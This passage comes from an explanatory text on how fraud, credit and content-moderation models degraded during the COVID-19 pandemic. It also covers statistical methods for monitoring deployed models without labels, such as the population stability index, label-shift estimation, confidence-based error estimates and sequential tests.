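Suppose 60% of frauds and 10% of honest payments are a customer's first purchase at a shop. A first purchase then multiplies the odds of fraud by 6. If lockdown raises the share of first purchases among honest payments to 30%, a first purchase should multiply the odds by only 2. A model trained on the old data still multiplies them by 6, so it overstates the odds of fraud for first purchases threefold. This is concept drift, even if fraudsters behave as before.

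In the example of a million payments, suppose the share of honest payments doubles in both the review band and the block band, while fraud stays the same. The company then blocks 1,980 honest payments instead of 990, and the precision of its blocks falls from 86% to 75%. Reviewers get 99,520 payments instead of 51,010. Using the EM method described earlier to correct the scores for a new base rate would make these errors worse, because it would treat the additional high scores as additional fraud.

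Trade publications reported this pattern at the time but gave no error rates. Central Banking's *Covid-19 frazzles AI fraud systems* describes banks whose systems produced false positives while fraud was rising. Chartis Research's *Fraud-busting in the new 'normal'* adds that many firms had fewer staff to investigate the alerts. The two outlets share a publisher, so they may not be independent sources.

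### A measured loss at a French bank

Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection*, measured how a model trained before the pandemic performed on later payments. They used records of online card payments from a major French bank, about 3 million from one country and 20 million from another. They trained LightGBM, a decision-tree model of the same general type as American Express's, on three quarters of the 2018 payments, then tested it without retraining on the rest of the 2018 payments and on payments from 2020.

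For one of their measures, they set the cutoff so that the model flagged exactly as many payments as there were frauds. At that cutoff, precision equals the true positive rate:

| | Country A, 2018 | Country A, 2020 | Country B, 2018 | Country B, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Precision and true positive rate | 21.5% | 0.7% | 17.2% | 0.5% |

The model's ranking of its highest-scoring cases had become almost useless. Moving the cutoff couldn't have restored the old performance, because the researchers had already reset it for each test.

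A fall in the fraud rate is an unlikely explanation. The bank keeps that rate confidential, but a detector that ranks payments at random has an average precision equal to it. In each country, the detectors that did little better than chance had almost the same average precision in both years, so the fraud rate probably changed little.

It's harder to say how much of the loss the pandemic caused. The model was two years old by 2020, so fraudsters had had time to change their methods. The researchers also merged two independent datasets, one for 2018 and 2019 and the other for 2020 and 2021. If some features were recorded differently in the two, the model would have done worse on the second even without a pandemic. A test on data from late 2019 would have shown the loss from age alone, but the researchers don't report one.

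They also tested methods that learn only what honest payments look like and flag anything unusual. Some of these lost little accuracy, but they were not very accurate to begin with. One had an AUC of 0.62 in country A in both years. Thimonier and colleagues conclude that LightGBM is still the better choice if the operator retrains it when the data change.

### Temporary rules and a late model

American Express had planned to finish rolling out a new fraud model in March 2020. When the pandemic began, the model's assumptions about spending no longer held, so the company stopped the rollout and rebuilt the model. In the meantime, staff added manual overrides for types of payment that the older model would wrongly flag as suspicious.

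Cybersource, a payment company owned by Visa, says it did something similar. Its analysts changed rules to reduce false positives and used an extra score, known as the "COVID-19 Score", while its models caught up. It says other vendors usually take 90 days to deliver a new model. These claims come from a page that promotes Cybersource's service and gives no before-and-after error rates. *New Behaviors Derail Old Training* reports that Featurespace, another vendor, adjusted its models for surges in purchases of power tools and gardening supplies.

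Staff can write an override quickly because they don't have to wait for labels, but it applies to fraudsters as well. If a company stops treating large supermarket purchases as suspicious, a thief can use a stolen card to buy gift cards at a supermarket. The date to end the override is also hard to choose, because shopping habits don't return to normal on a fixed day.

The new American Express model took much longer. The company ran its tests on rented computers, and demand for them rose so sharply during lockdown that testing one idea could take up to a month. The testing stage, which normally takes weeks, lasted from about March to September. Staff worked at weekends, when they could get more computing time, and compared how the model treated data from different periods.

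They also added features to analyse customers' replies to fraud alerts faster. Blocked payments usually get no label, and these replies partly solve that problem. A customer who confirms that a declined payment was genuine reveals a false positive, the typical error of March 2020, within minutes, whereas missed fraud may still take weeks to appear.

The model went live for 10% of cardholders in mid-November 2020 and for all 112 million cards in January 2021. The rollout took nearly a year when it should have taken about three months. Staff checked for complaints for two weeks and Tech Brew reports no major problems, but the company didn't publish error rates for the old model, the overrides or the new model, so the account doesn't show how well the response worked.

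### Missed payments that credit records didn't show

Credit models had a different problem, because the pandemic changed the labels. In the United States, the CARES Act, a March 2020 relief law, let people with federally backed mortgages pause payments for up to a year and automatically paused federal student loan payments. Lenders may normally report a paused loan as past due, but the law required them to report it as current if the borrower had been up to date when the pause began. Goodman, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020*, note that some loans already in arrears also became "current".

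Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021) reports data from the New York Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, on mortgage forbearance, a pause in payments. About 8% of borrowers were behind on their mortgages when they entered forbearance, and credit records then showed the vast majority of these late borrowers as current.

Scores rose as a result, although economists disagree about how much of the rise came from forbearance. Goodman and colleagues think it was the main cause. The 10th and 25th percentile scores rose sharply soon after the pandemic began, and among borrowers in the bottom quarter, recorded late payments fell most for mortgages and student loans, where relief was compulsory. eMarketer's *Fed issues warning on credit scoring system post-pandemic* summarizes a New York Fed analysis in which scores rose by an average of 14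 points for homeowners in forbearance and 7 points for other borrowers. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so forbearance didn't necessarily cause the 7-point gap.

Kowalik, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*, argue that scores rose mainly because of lower credit card utilization, the share of their card limits that people were using. Utilization fell most among households with the lowest scores, whose scores also rose most. They agree that forbearance protected borrowers who used it from large drops in their scores.

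This disagreement affects how much of the rise a lender should trust. A borrower who used a relief cheque to pay off a credit card owes less, though the debt may return, while one whose missed payments appear as current is no safer than before. If Kowalik and colleagues are right, more of the rise reflected a real improvement, though perhaps a temporary one.

Lenders seem not to have fully trusted the higher scores. Among borrowers in the bottom quarter, the success rate of credit applications fell sharply early in the pandemic and stayed low, and banks reported tightening their lending standards overall. Goodman and colleagues note that people also applied for less credit. Their data don't show whether lenders raised their score cutoffs or relied more on other information, but either response would have limited the harm from inflated scores.

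### The changed meaning of a score of 620

Credit scores below 620 are often called subprime. During the pandemic, the share of US borrowers with subprime scores fell from about 23% to 18%. Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Credit Score Migration*, found that the delinquency rate on subprime car loans (the share of balances at least 30 days late) rose from 12% in late 2019 to 15% in the third quarter of 2023. To find out why, they recalculated the 2023 rate using each borrower's score from late 2019.

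The table compares the two calculations for car loans. The last two rows follow from their published figures:

| Car loans, third quarter of 2023 | Recent scores | Scores from late 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of balances below 620 | 16.9% | 24.0% |
| Delinquency below 620 | 15.2% | 10.4% |
| Delinquency at 620 or above | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Share of delinquent balances below 620 | 74% | 72% |

For the same loans, the subprime delinquency rate is 15.2% when recent scores define the group and 10.4% when scores from 2019 do. Credit cards had a similar gap, with rates of 15.4% and 9.5%. Many of the borrowers who had moved above 620 were safer than those who stayed below, so the remaining group looked worse after they left. A lender that expected the subprime group to perform as it had in 2019 would have been wrong partly because the people in it had changed.

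However, these figures don't show that the scores had stopped ranking borrowers by risk. The group below 620 on recent scores held slightly more of the delinquent car-loan balances than the group below 620 on 2019 scores, but a much smaller share of all balances. The recent scores therefore ranked borrowers better, as one would expect from newer information. Testing whether the pandemic weakened the scores would require comparing equally recent scores from before and after it, which Driscoll and colleagues didn't set out to do.

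The St. Louis Fed's *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise* (2023) comes closer to such a test. It finds that the gap in credit card delinquency between two groups of borrowers widened after the pandemic began and stayed wider than in the past. People whose scores had improved were late unusually often. According to the study, this is suggestive evidence that people who gained points during the pandemic differed financially from those who had gained them earlier. If so, the same improvement in a score no longer implied the same fall in risk, which is concept drift.

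### Why retraining on 2020 could mislead a lender

A fraud team could expect its model to improve when it added new payments to the training data, but a lender that added loans from 2020 risked training on wrong labels. Suppose 10 of every 100 borrowers with a certain score would normally default. In 2020, payment relief keeps 6 of those 10 from being recorded as defaulters, so the lender sees a default rate of 4%. If the highest rate it accepts is 5%, it lowers its cutoff to include this group. After relief ends, the group's default rate returns to 10%.

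Few mortgages made during the pandemic were labelled as defaults, even though unemployment reached 14.8%. In *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026), a study of US mortgages, the recorded default rate was 0.83% to 0.89% for loans made in 2015 and 2016, 0.68% for loans made in 2020 and 1.00% for those made in 2021. Forbearance is one explanation, but unemployment also soon fell again, and house prices boomed, so borrowers in trouble could sell their homes instead of defaulting.

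The study's models use the early months of a loan as input. Forbearance and similar arrangements affected those months for 7.2% of the loans made in the first quarter of 2020, but for only about 0.5% by 2021. A lender could therefore leave out or mark the most affected loans instead of discarding the whole period. Adding information about the wider economy helped the models only a quarter to a third as much as it had for the crisis of 2007 to 2009. A model that has learned how unemployment leads to defaults in an ordinary recession can go wrong when government intervention weakens that link.

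In August 2020, the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, report that around 35% of the banks said their models performed worse. They think the likely cause was large changes in the economy, including unemployment and paused mortgages, which meant both machine learning and traditional models needed recalibration.

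The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) is based on a sample of 26 banks holding about 88% of all UK bank assets, so about nine banks reported a decline. The survey covered models for many purposes, not only credit, and asked for the direction of the effect and whether it was small or large, not for error rates. A bank that hadn't noticed its models getting worse would also have reported no problem. The Bank of England concluded that banks needed more continuous monitoring, because testing a model once before use isn't enough when conditions change.

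The British government fully guaranteed Bounce Back Loans to businesses, and lenders made them without using scores or otherwise assessing whether applicants were creditworthy. The repayment records therefore include businesses that lenders would normally have refused, whose outcomes are rarely available for training a credit model. But borrowers who know that the government will cover the loss may behave differently from other borrowers, which limits what lenders can learn from these records.

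### What happens when the review band has no reviewers

Platforms lost human reviewers before anyone could tell whether their moderation models had become worse. Facebook sent all its content reviewers home in March 2020, and YouTube relied more on software so its reviewers could stay home. The companies expected mistakes. Connecticut Public (2020) reported on March 31 that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had warned the company might be a little less effective for a while, and that Twitter and YouTube had given similar warnings.

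Losing reviewers changes the results of a three-band policy even if the model and the cases stay the same. Suppose the company in the payment example can no longer review any payments. If it blocks the whole review band, it stops 8,500 of the 10,000 frauds but also blocks 49,500 honest payments, so the precision of its blocks falls from 86% to 15%. If it approves the whole band, precision stays at 86%, but 4,000 frauds get through instead of 1,500.

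YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* describes the same choice. The company let software remove more videos, knowing that some of them broke no rules. Removing only what its remaining reviewers had time to check would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. For violent extremism and child safety, the company accepted lower accuracy, and removals in these areas more than tripled.

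YouTube also reduced the harm of wrongful removals. It stopped issuing strikes, which are penalties against a channel, when no person had reviewed the video, unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules. Under the earlier rule for setting cutoffs, less harmful mistakes justify a lower cutoff. For example, if dropping the strike halves the harm of a wrongful removal, a cutoff of 0.90 should fall to about 0.82.

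### Removals and appeals on YouTube

YouTube's quarterly figures for 2020 show what followed. The number of removals in the second quarter comes from Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter*, the number for the first quarter from the Cato Institute, and the numbers of appeals from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*:

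| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals per 1,000 removals | 27 | 29 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated per 1,000 removals | 7 | 14 |

By these counts removals rose by 87%, though YouTube says they more than doubled from the previous quarter. People appealed nearly the same share of removals as before, but their appeals were twice as likely to succeed. YouTube had prepared for this by assigning more staff to appeals.

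Based on the reinstated videos, at least about 1.4% of removals were wrong, assuming the staff who handled appeals judged correctly. The true share was probably higher, because most people whose videos are removed don't appeal. But the 50% success rate of appeals doesn't mean that half of all removals were wrong, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

The figures also don't show how much of the change came from YouTube's choice and how much from a decline in its models. The choice alone could have doubled the success rate of appeals, since reviewers had previously rejected millions of the software's suggestions each quarter before any video came down. The threefold rise in the two areas where YouTube accepted lower accuracy also suggests that the choice had an effect. But people were posting about new subjects, which the models may have handled worse. To measure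 the models' decline, YouTube would have needed reviewers to check a sample of videos that scored above the old cutoff and compare the share of violations with the share before the pandemic. It published no such comparison.

### Categories that depended on people at Facebook

The effects at Facebook differed by type of content. Rosen (2020) reports in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that the company acted against 22.5 million pieces of hate speech on Facebook in the second quarter, up from 9.6 million in the first. Rosen, who ran this work, attributes the increase to better detection software and its extension to more languages. Over the same period, the company acted on less content about suicide and self-injury on both Facebook and Instagram, and on less child nudity and sexual exploitation on Instagram.

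In Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020), Rosen explains that reviewers couldn't easily examine graphic material at home with other people around. Software also applies each reviewer's decision to many similar posts. If each decision removes a post and nine copies of it, losing 1,000 decisions means 10,000 fewer removals. With fewer reviewers available, the company used a model to rank posts by severity so that reviewers would see the most harmful ones first. This made better use of their time, but their decisions became less representative of ordinary cases.

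The fall in Facebook's action on suicide and self-injury content began too early for the lack of reviewers to explain all of it. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide* reports that Facebook acted on 5 million pieces of this content in the last quarter of 2019, 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second. Reviewers went home only in March, so most of the decline probably came before the lockdowns. Comparing the second quarter of 2020 only with the end of 2019 would overstate the pandemic's effect.

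The recovery in enforcement is better evidence that reviewers mattered. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*, reports that the company acted on 277,400 pieces of suicide and self-injury content on Instagram in the second quarter and 1.3 million in the third. In the fourth quarter, the number rose to 3.4 million on Instagram and from 1.3 million to 2.5 million on Facebook. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020* (2021) attributes both fourth-quarter increases to more reviewer capacity. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* lists later revisions to some 2020 figures, including those for suicide content on Facebook, so small differences between quarters are weak evidence.

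None of these numbers measures accuracy. A rise in hate speech removals could mean that the software found more real violations, that it made more mistakes or that people posted more hate speech. Appeals normally give some indication of how many mistakes were made, but Facebook couldn't always offer them in the second quarter. It let users record their disagreement instead, and staff looked for patterns in these responses and restored some posts. YouTube kept appeals open and therefore published more evidence of its errors. An outsider who compared only successful appeals could wrongly conclude that Facebook had made fewer errors.

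During that quarter, Facebook also stopped measuring how often people saw violent content or nudity. It published its first estimate for hate speech in the third quarter, when hate speech made up 10 or 11 of every 10,000 content views. Without an earlier estimate for comparison, this figure can't show whether the extra removals reduced how much hate speech people saw.

### Detection, response and recovery

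In all three fields, operators responded within weeks, but recovery took much longer:

| | Fraud | Credit | Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest evidence of errors | Replies to alerts, within minutes | Missed payments, after relief ended | Appeals, within the quarter |
| First response | Manual overrides in March 2020 | Stricter lending early in the pandemic | More automatic removals from March 2020 |
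| Recovery | American Express's new model on all cards in January 2021 | Score changes still affected subprime delinquency rates in late 2023 | Facebook's review staff still below normal at the end of 2020 |

How quickly errors were detected depended mostly on how long labels took to arrive. A cardholder could correct a wrongful decline at once, while a lender might have to wait until a payment pause ended and the borrower missed a payment. Recovery depended on something different in each field, and a better model wouldn't have removed all of the delays. American Express needed computing time and new data, lenders needed relief programmes to end and records to fill up again, and the platforms needed human reviewers. Neowin's *Facebook saw a drop in hate speech prevalence during Q4 2020* reports that Facebook expected its review staff to stay reduced until vaccines were widely available. YouTube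 also brought back human moderators after finding that its software removed too many videos, according to YouGov.

The pandemic provides much less evidence about how quickly operators notice a change, because everyone knew about this one. Staff at American Express watched for disruptions around the clock, platforms warned in advance that they would make mistakes, and lenders could read the relief law. It is also hard to tell what would have happened to the models without the pandemic, because no similar group of companies escaped it.

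Ordinary drift comes with no such warning. In October 2019, American Express found that its cards were being declined at a US music festival, and its team in India spent about an hour discussing possible causes, such as a temporary shop or a faulty payment terminal, before finding the answer. That problem was visible because customers' cards didn't work at the till. Slower changes can go unnoticed for longer. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) measured changes in Brazilian credit data from before and during the pandemic, using features such as whether people paid their card bills on time. The mix of cases was already moving away from its starting point before the first lockdown, when there was no event to prompt a lender to check its cutoff.

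## Monitoring a deployed model without labels

A payment company knows each payment's score immediately, but it may wait weeks to learn which payments were fraud. In the meantime, it can compare new scores with old ones, or use the new scores to estimate how many errors the model makes. A comparison shows only that something has changed. An error estimate is more useful, but it depends on an assumption about what kind of change has happened. Unlabelled data can sometimes refute that assumption but never confirm it.

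### The population stability index

Lenders wait especially long for outcomes. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures*, describe a lender that needs 12 months to compare predicted defaults with actual ones. Until then, it checks whether its customers still resemble those it built the model on, usually with the population stability index (PSI). The lender sorts cases into groups, such as score bands. If group $i$ held a share $q_i$ of cases when the lender built the model and holds a share $p_i$ now, then

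$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (p_i-q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

A group adds to the total whether its share grows or shrinks, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Du Pisanie and colleagues credit Lewis with the rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 calls for a closer look, and anything above 0.25 is a serious shift. Some firms instead use a single alarm level of 0.2, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*.

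Here is the calculation for the million payments when fraud falls from 1% to 0.2% and nothing else changes:

| | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve band | 94.20% | 94.84% | 0.00004 |
| Review band | 5.10% | 4.94% | 0.00005 |
| Block band | 0.70% | 0.22% | 0.00554 |

The total PSI is about 0.006, far below the first alarm level, although the precision of the block band has fallen from 86% to 55%. If fraud disappeared entirely, PSI would be only 0.012, and fraud would have to rise to about 8.6% of payments before PSI reached 0.1. PSI barely changes here because it measures how much of the traffic has moved, and over 99% of payments are in the same bands as before. The company could detect the change more easily by counting its blocks, which have fallen by 69%.

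A statistical test has the opposite fault of flagging harmless changes when the sample is large. With a million payments and three bands, PSI would exceed 0.000006 by chance only 5% of the time. A test using that threshold would clearly detect the fall in fraud, but it would also flag a harmless increase of 1,000 payments in the review band. Du Pisanie and colleagues therefore doubt the value of such tests on large samples. They also find the fixed alarm levels hard to justify. For example, with ten equal groups and only about 170 customers, PSI would exceed 0.1 by chance about 5% of the time.

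Even a large, real change in the data may not matter. du Pisanie and colleagues describe a model that treats recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. A new lender runs a check on everybody for its advertising, so every customer gains an enquiry, though nobody has become more likely to default. Shifts can also offset each other. If one feature moves customers towards higher risk and another towards lower risk, the average predicted risk may stay the same while the population changes.

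### Estimating the base rate from the share of blocked payments

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) begins with a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The model normally flags 0.1% of patients, but one week in January it flags 5%. The hospital wants to know how common pneumonia really is without waiting for doctors to diagnose everyone.

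Their method, black-box shift estimation, uses only the model's decisions. For one cutoff, the share of flagged cases is $bT+(1-b)F$, where $b$ is the base rate, $T$ the true positive rate and $F$ the false positive rate. Solving for $b$ gives

$$b=\frac{\text{flagged share}-F}{T-F}.$$

The company now blocks 0.2198% of its payments. Its high cutoff has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, so the estimate is (0.002198 − 0.001) / (0.6 − 0.001), or 0.2%, which is correct.

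Unlike the EM estimate, this one doesn't need calibrated scores, but it does need old labelled data with examples of every class and a pure label shift, so that $T$ and $F$ are the same as before. The model also has to flag bad cases at a different rate from good ones, because otherwise the formula divides by zero. If the two rates are close, small random changes in the flagged share cause large errors in the estimate.

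The estimate is also noisy when flags are rare. An estimate from a million payments would usually fall between 0.185% and 0.215%. One from 10,000 payments, of which the company blocks about 22, could easily be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.35%.

Lipton and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the base rate has changed if and only if the model's mix of decisions has. An operator can therefore test for a label shift by comparing old decisions with new ones. On images of handwritten digits, such a test kept to its intended false-alarm rate and detected shifts nearly as well as a test that used the true labels. But that result applies only to label shifts, and an operator rarely knows in advance whether a shift is of that kind.

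A company with two cutoffs can partly check this by comparing the base rates they give. Its low cutoff has a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 5%, and 5.16% of payments now score above it. The formula gives 0.2% again, as it should after a pure label shift. In the earlier holiday example, fraud stays at 1% while the share of honest payments in the review band doubles. The low cutoff then gives a base rate of 7.1% while the high cutoff still gives 1%, so the company can tell that it shouldn't correct its scores.

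### Two explanations for the same scores

The two estimates can also agree and both be wrong. When blocks fall by 69%, fraudsters may have given up, so that fraud really is down to 0.2%. Or fraud may still be 1% of payments, but the fraudsters have learned to look honest, and 79% of their payments now score in the approve band, 9% in the review band and 12% in the block band. Honest customers behave as before under both explanations:

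| Per million payments | Fraudsters gave up | Fraudsters adapted |
|---|---|---|
| True fraud rate | 0.2% | 1% |
| Payments in the approve band | 948,400 | 948,400 |
| Payments in the review band | 49,402 | 49,410 |
| Payments in the block band | 2,198 | 2,190 |
| Precision of the block band | 54.6% | 54.8% |
| Frauds approved | 300 | 7,900 |

The band counts differ by at most eight payments, much less than they would vary by chance. PSI is 0.006 either way, and both cutoffs give an estimated fraud rate of 0.2%. But the company approves 26 times as many frauds if the fraudsters have adapted.

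Correcting the scores for the new base rate makes them accurate again if fraudsters have given up. But if they have adapted, the correction lowers every score even though payments in the approve band have become riskier. A company that keeps its cutoff at 0.90 then blocks even fewer frauds.

Investigating the blocked payments wouldn't show whether the fraudsters had adapted or given up, because about 55% of those payments are fraud in both cases. Reviewers would help more, since they would find about 900 frauds if the fraudsters had adapted and 500 if they had given up. But fraudsters could remove this difference by avoiding the review band too. If only 500 of their payments landed there, the band would shrink by less than 1% and contain the usual share of fraud for a quiet month.

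The full data may show more than the three bands do. The adapted frauds add thousands of payments to the approve band, and if the frauds share a delivery address or an odd purchase time, an analyst may find the cluster. Fraudsters who copy honest purchases more closely leave fewer such patterns.

### Error estimates from the model's own confidence

If a score is calibrated, an operator can predict errors by adding up scores, a method called confidence-based performance estimation. If blocked cases have an average score of 0.86, 86% of them should be fraud. The sum of the scores for approved cases should equal the number of missed frauds. The open-source tool NannyML includes a version of this method.

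The method assumes that the scores are still calibrated on the new data. Suppose the company uses the old fraud rate of each payment's band as its score. After the fall in blocks, the method predicts 86% precision and 1,510 missed frauds. The true precision is about 55%, and the true number of missed frauds is 300 if the fraudsters gave up and 7,900 if they didn't. If the company corrects the scores to a base rate of 0.2% before adding them up, it predicts 300 missed frauds, which is right only if the fraudsters gave up. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* explains that concept drift damages calibration, so the method becomes unreliable just when an operator most needs it, and then usually makes the model look better than it is.

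A simpler version, average confidence, estimates accuracy as the average probability the model gives to its chosen answers. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, explain mathematically why it tends to overstate accuracy after a shift. The method in effect treats the model's own answers as the correct labels, and no other labels could fit the model's probabilities better. It therefore gives a high accuracy estimate to a model that confidently mistakes waves for ships.

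Average thresholded confidence is designed to be less sensitive to the exact probabilities. The operator uses labelled data to choose a confidence level so that the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate. If the model got 80 of 1,000 labelled cases wrong and 80 cases had a confidence below 0.7, the level is 0.7. If 150 of the next 1,000 cases fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 15%. This estimate assumes that the relationship between confidence and errors stays the same, but concept drift can change it.

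Garg and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They also showed that no method can reliably estimate accuracy from unlabelled data without an assumption about how the data have changed. In the payment example, any method that uses only the band counts gives the same answer whether fraudsters gave up or adapted, so it must be wrong in at least one case. Deng proved a similar result for payments whose labels have not yet arrived.

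Zang and colleagues compared these methods on radar recordings made off the Chinese coast over three days, in which the waves changed from hour to hour. They trained eight detectors, each on a single recording, and tested each on the 70 others. When the task was to tell targets from waves, these were the average gaps between the estimated and true error rates, weighted so that severe failures counted as much as mild ones:

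| Method | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 27.1 |
| Zang and colleagues' method | 2.2 |

The method pairs the model's probabilities with a set of labels in the same proportions as the training data, choosing the pairing with the smallest total mismatch. It then counts the mismatches above a level set on labelled data. The large improvement depends on targets being as common as they were in the training data. That was a reasonable assumption for radar recordings of the same stretch of sea, but a fraud team often can't assume that fraud will stay equally common.

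When the same idea is applied to payments, this choice can determine whether a warning is correct. If the company assumes that fraud is still 1% of payments and sees that it blocks 0.22%, it will conclude that at least 0.78% of all payments are frauds it hasn't blocked. That warning is justified if the fraudsters adapted, since the true figure is then 0.88%, but false if they gave up, since it is then 0.08%. Black-box shift estimation assumes that frauds look the same and allows the base rate to vary, whereas this method fixes the base rate and allows their appearance to vary.

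Accuracy also means little when bad cases are rare. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, address this with MOVAL, a tool that corrects the model's confidence separately for each class. Models trained on unbalanced data tend to be too confident about the common class and not confident enough about the rare one, so a single correction can give the right estimate of overall accuracy but wrong estimates for both classes. Separate corrections also allow the tool to estimate precision and the true positive rate.

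Across 6,572 test settings, MOVAL reduced the estimation error by 43% in real-world image classification and by over half in tasks that mark out regions of an image, compared with earlier methods. The changes in those tests came mostly from how the images were taken, for example with a different scanner. Switching scanners isn't an attempt to deceive the model, so the results are weak evidence of how MOVAL would perform against fraudsters who imitate honest customers.

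### Agreement between models

An operator can also train a second model and measure how often the two disagree. If they make different mistakes, a rise in disagreement suggests that at least one is failing on the new data. In the falsified-transactions study, for example, the two models the payment company compared disagreed more often after the attacks intensified.

The method depends on the models' errors staying different enough to produce disagreements. Zang and colleagues point out that two models with the same training data and design often make the same mistakes. If both approve a fraud, they agree, so the method counts the decision as correct.

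One remedy is to use a second model trained on different data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, use a foundation model trained on a wide range of images and captions. Their method, FRAP, adjusts the foundation model's confidence to match that of the model under test, then combines the two models' predictions, giving more weight to the more confident one. It estimates the tested model's accuracy from how well that model agrees with the combined predictions.

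FRAP was only slightly more accurate on average than the next-best method. Its estimates were off by an average of 6.53 percentage points, compared with 6.72, and it was the most accurate on 6 of 18 datasets. With a different foundation model, its average error was 7.32 points, higher than the next-best method's. FRAP also assumes covariate shift. A foundation model that recognizes dogs in unfamiliar photographs can help when the camera changes, but an equally broad model of honest purchases would not reveal a fraud that copies them exactly.

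### Changed customers and broken data

As Sadeghian and colleagues warned, software faults can look like real changes. If a faulty connection to the customer database sets every account's age to zero, the company seems to have gained thousands of new customers. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a model that predicts which users will leave a music streaming service. Users who listen less are more likely to leave, so a real drop in listening raises the true risk. A failed join between two data tables can make the data show the same drop even though everyone listens as much as before.

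The researchers created both situations and tested two ways to estimate the model's F1 score. Importance weighting gives more weight to past labelled cases that resemble current ones, which assumes that the users have changed. Optimal transport, in the version they tested, pairs new records with old labelled ones and keeps the old labels, which assumes that only the recording has changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate, along with the error from assuming that performance hadn't changed at all:

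| | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both at once | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption held but otherwise did worse than assuming no change. Neither method helped when both changes happened together. In this case, the operator can inspect its own software, an option it doesn't have with fraudsters. A log entry showing that half the records failed to match is better evidence of the cause than any comparison of scores.

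### False alarms from repeated tests

*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, all at American Express, 2025) presents a detector for very large datasets. The detector splits the training data, a reference set from the same period and the new data into equal numbers of batches. For each training batch, it measures the distance to a reference batch and to a new batch. If the data haven't changed, the two distances should be equal on average, and a t-test checks whether they are. Working in batches takes much less computing time than comparing the whole sets repeatedly.

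Tan and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 5% and ran 100 simulations for each setting, using 5,000 artificial cases with 100 features. They deliberately made the shifts hard to detect, such as a change of 0.03 standard deviations in the average of every feature. The t-test assumes that batches are independent, but batches of real payments may not be. If one fraud campaign or holiday sale spans several batches, false alarms can become more frequent. Tan and colleagues also state that, without labels, a detector can find only drift that changes the features.

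A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. A company that runs such a test every day should expect about 18 false alarms a year. Over 30 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%.

Sequential tests limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period instead. One kind works like a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. For example, a company starts with one imaginary unit of money and bets each day that the share of suspicious scores will be above its usual median. A win multiplies the money by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If nothing has changed, wins and losses are equally likely, so the company gains nothing on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. It can therefore check every day and raise an alarm at 20 units, and the chance of a false alarm stays within 5% however long it monitors. Eight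 wins in a row would trigger the alarm, because $1.5^8$ is about 25.6.

This guarantee assumes that, without a change, the results are as random as coin tosses. A rise in spending every December would violate that assumption. WATCH, a 2025 method by Prinster and colleagues, reweights cases so that the test can adapt to mild covariate shift. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026), WATCH detects harmful shifts quickly and classifies them as concept drift or extreme covariate shift. But recognizing pure concept drift requires true outcomes, so in fraud detection that part of the test would run weeks behind.

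Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, measured both detection and false alarms when monitoring Llama Guard 3, a classifier that blocks unsafe exchanges with a chat model. Small additional models, trained on labelled examples, use the classifier's internal state to estimate the chance that each decision is wrong. Monitoring then needs no labels. A sequential test raises an alarm when the number of probable errors stays above its normal level.

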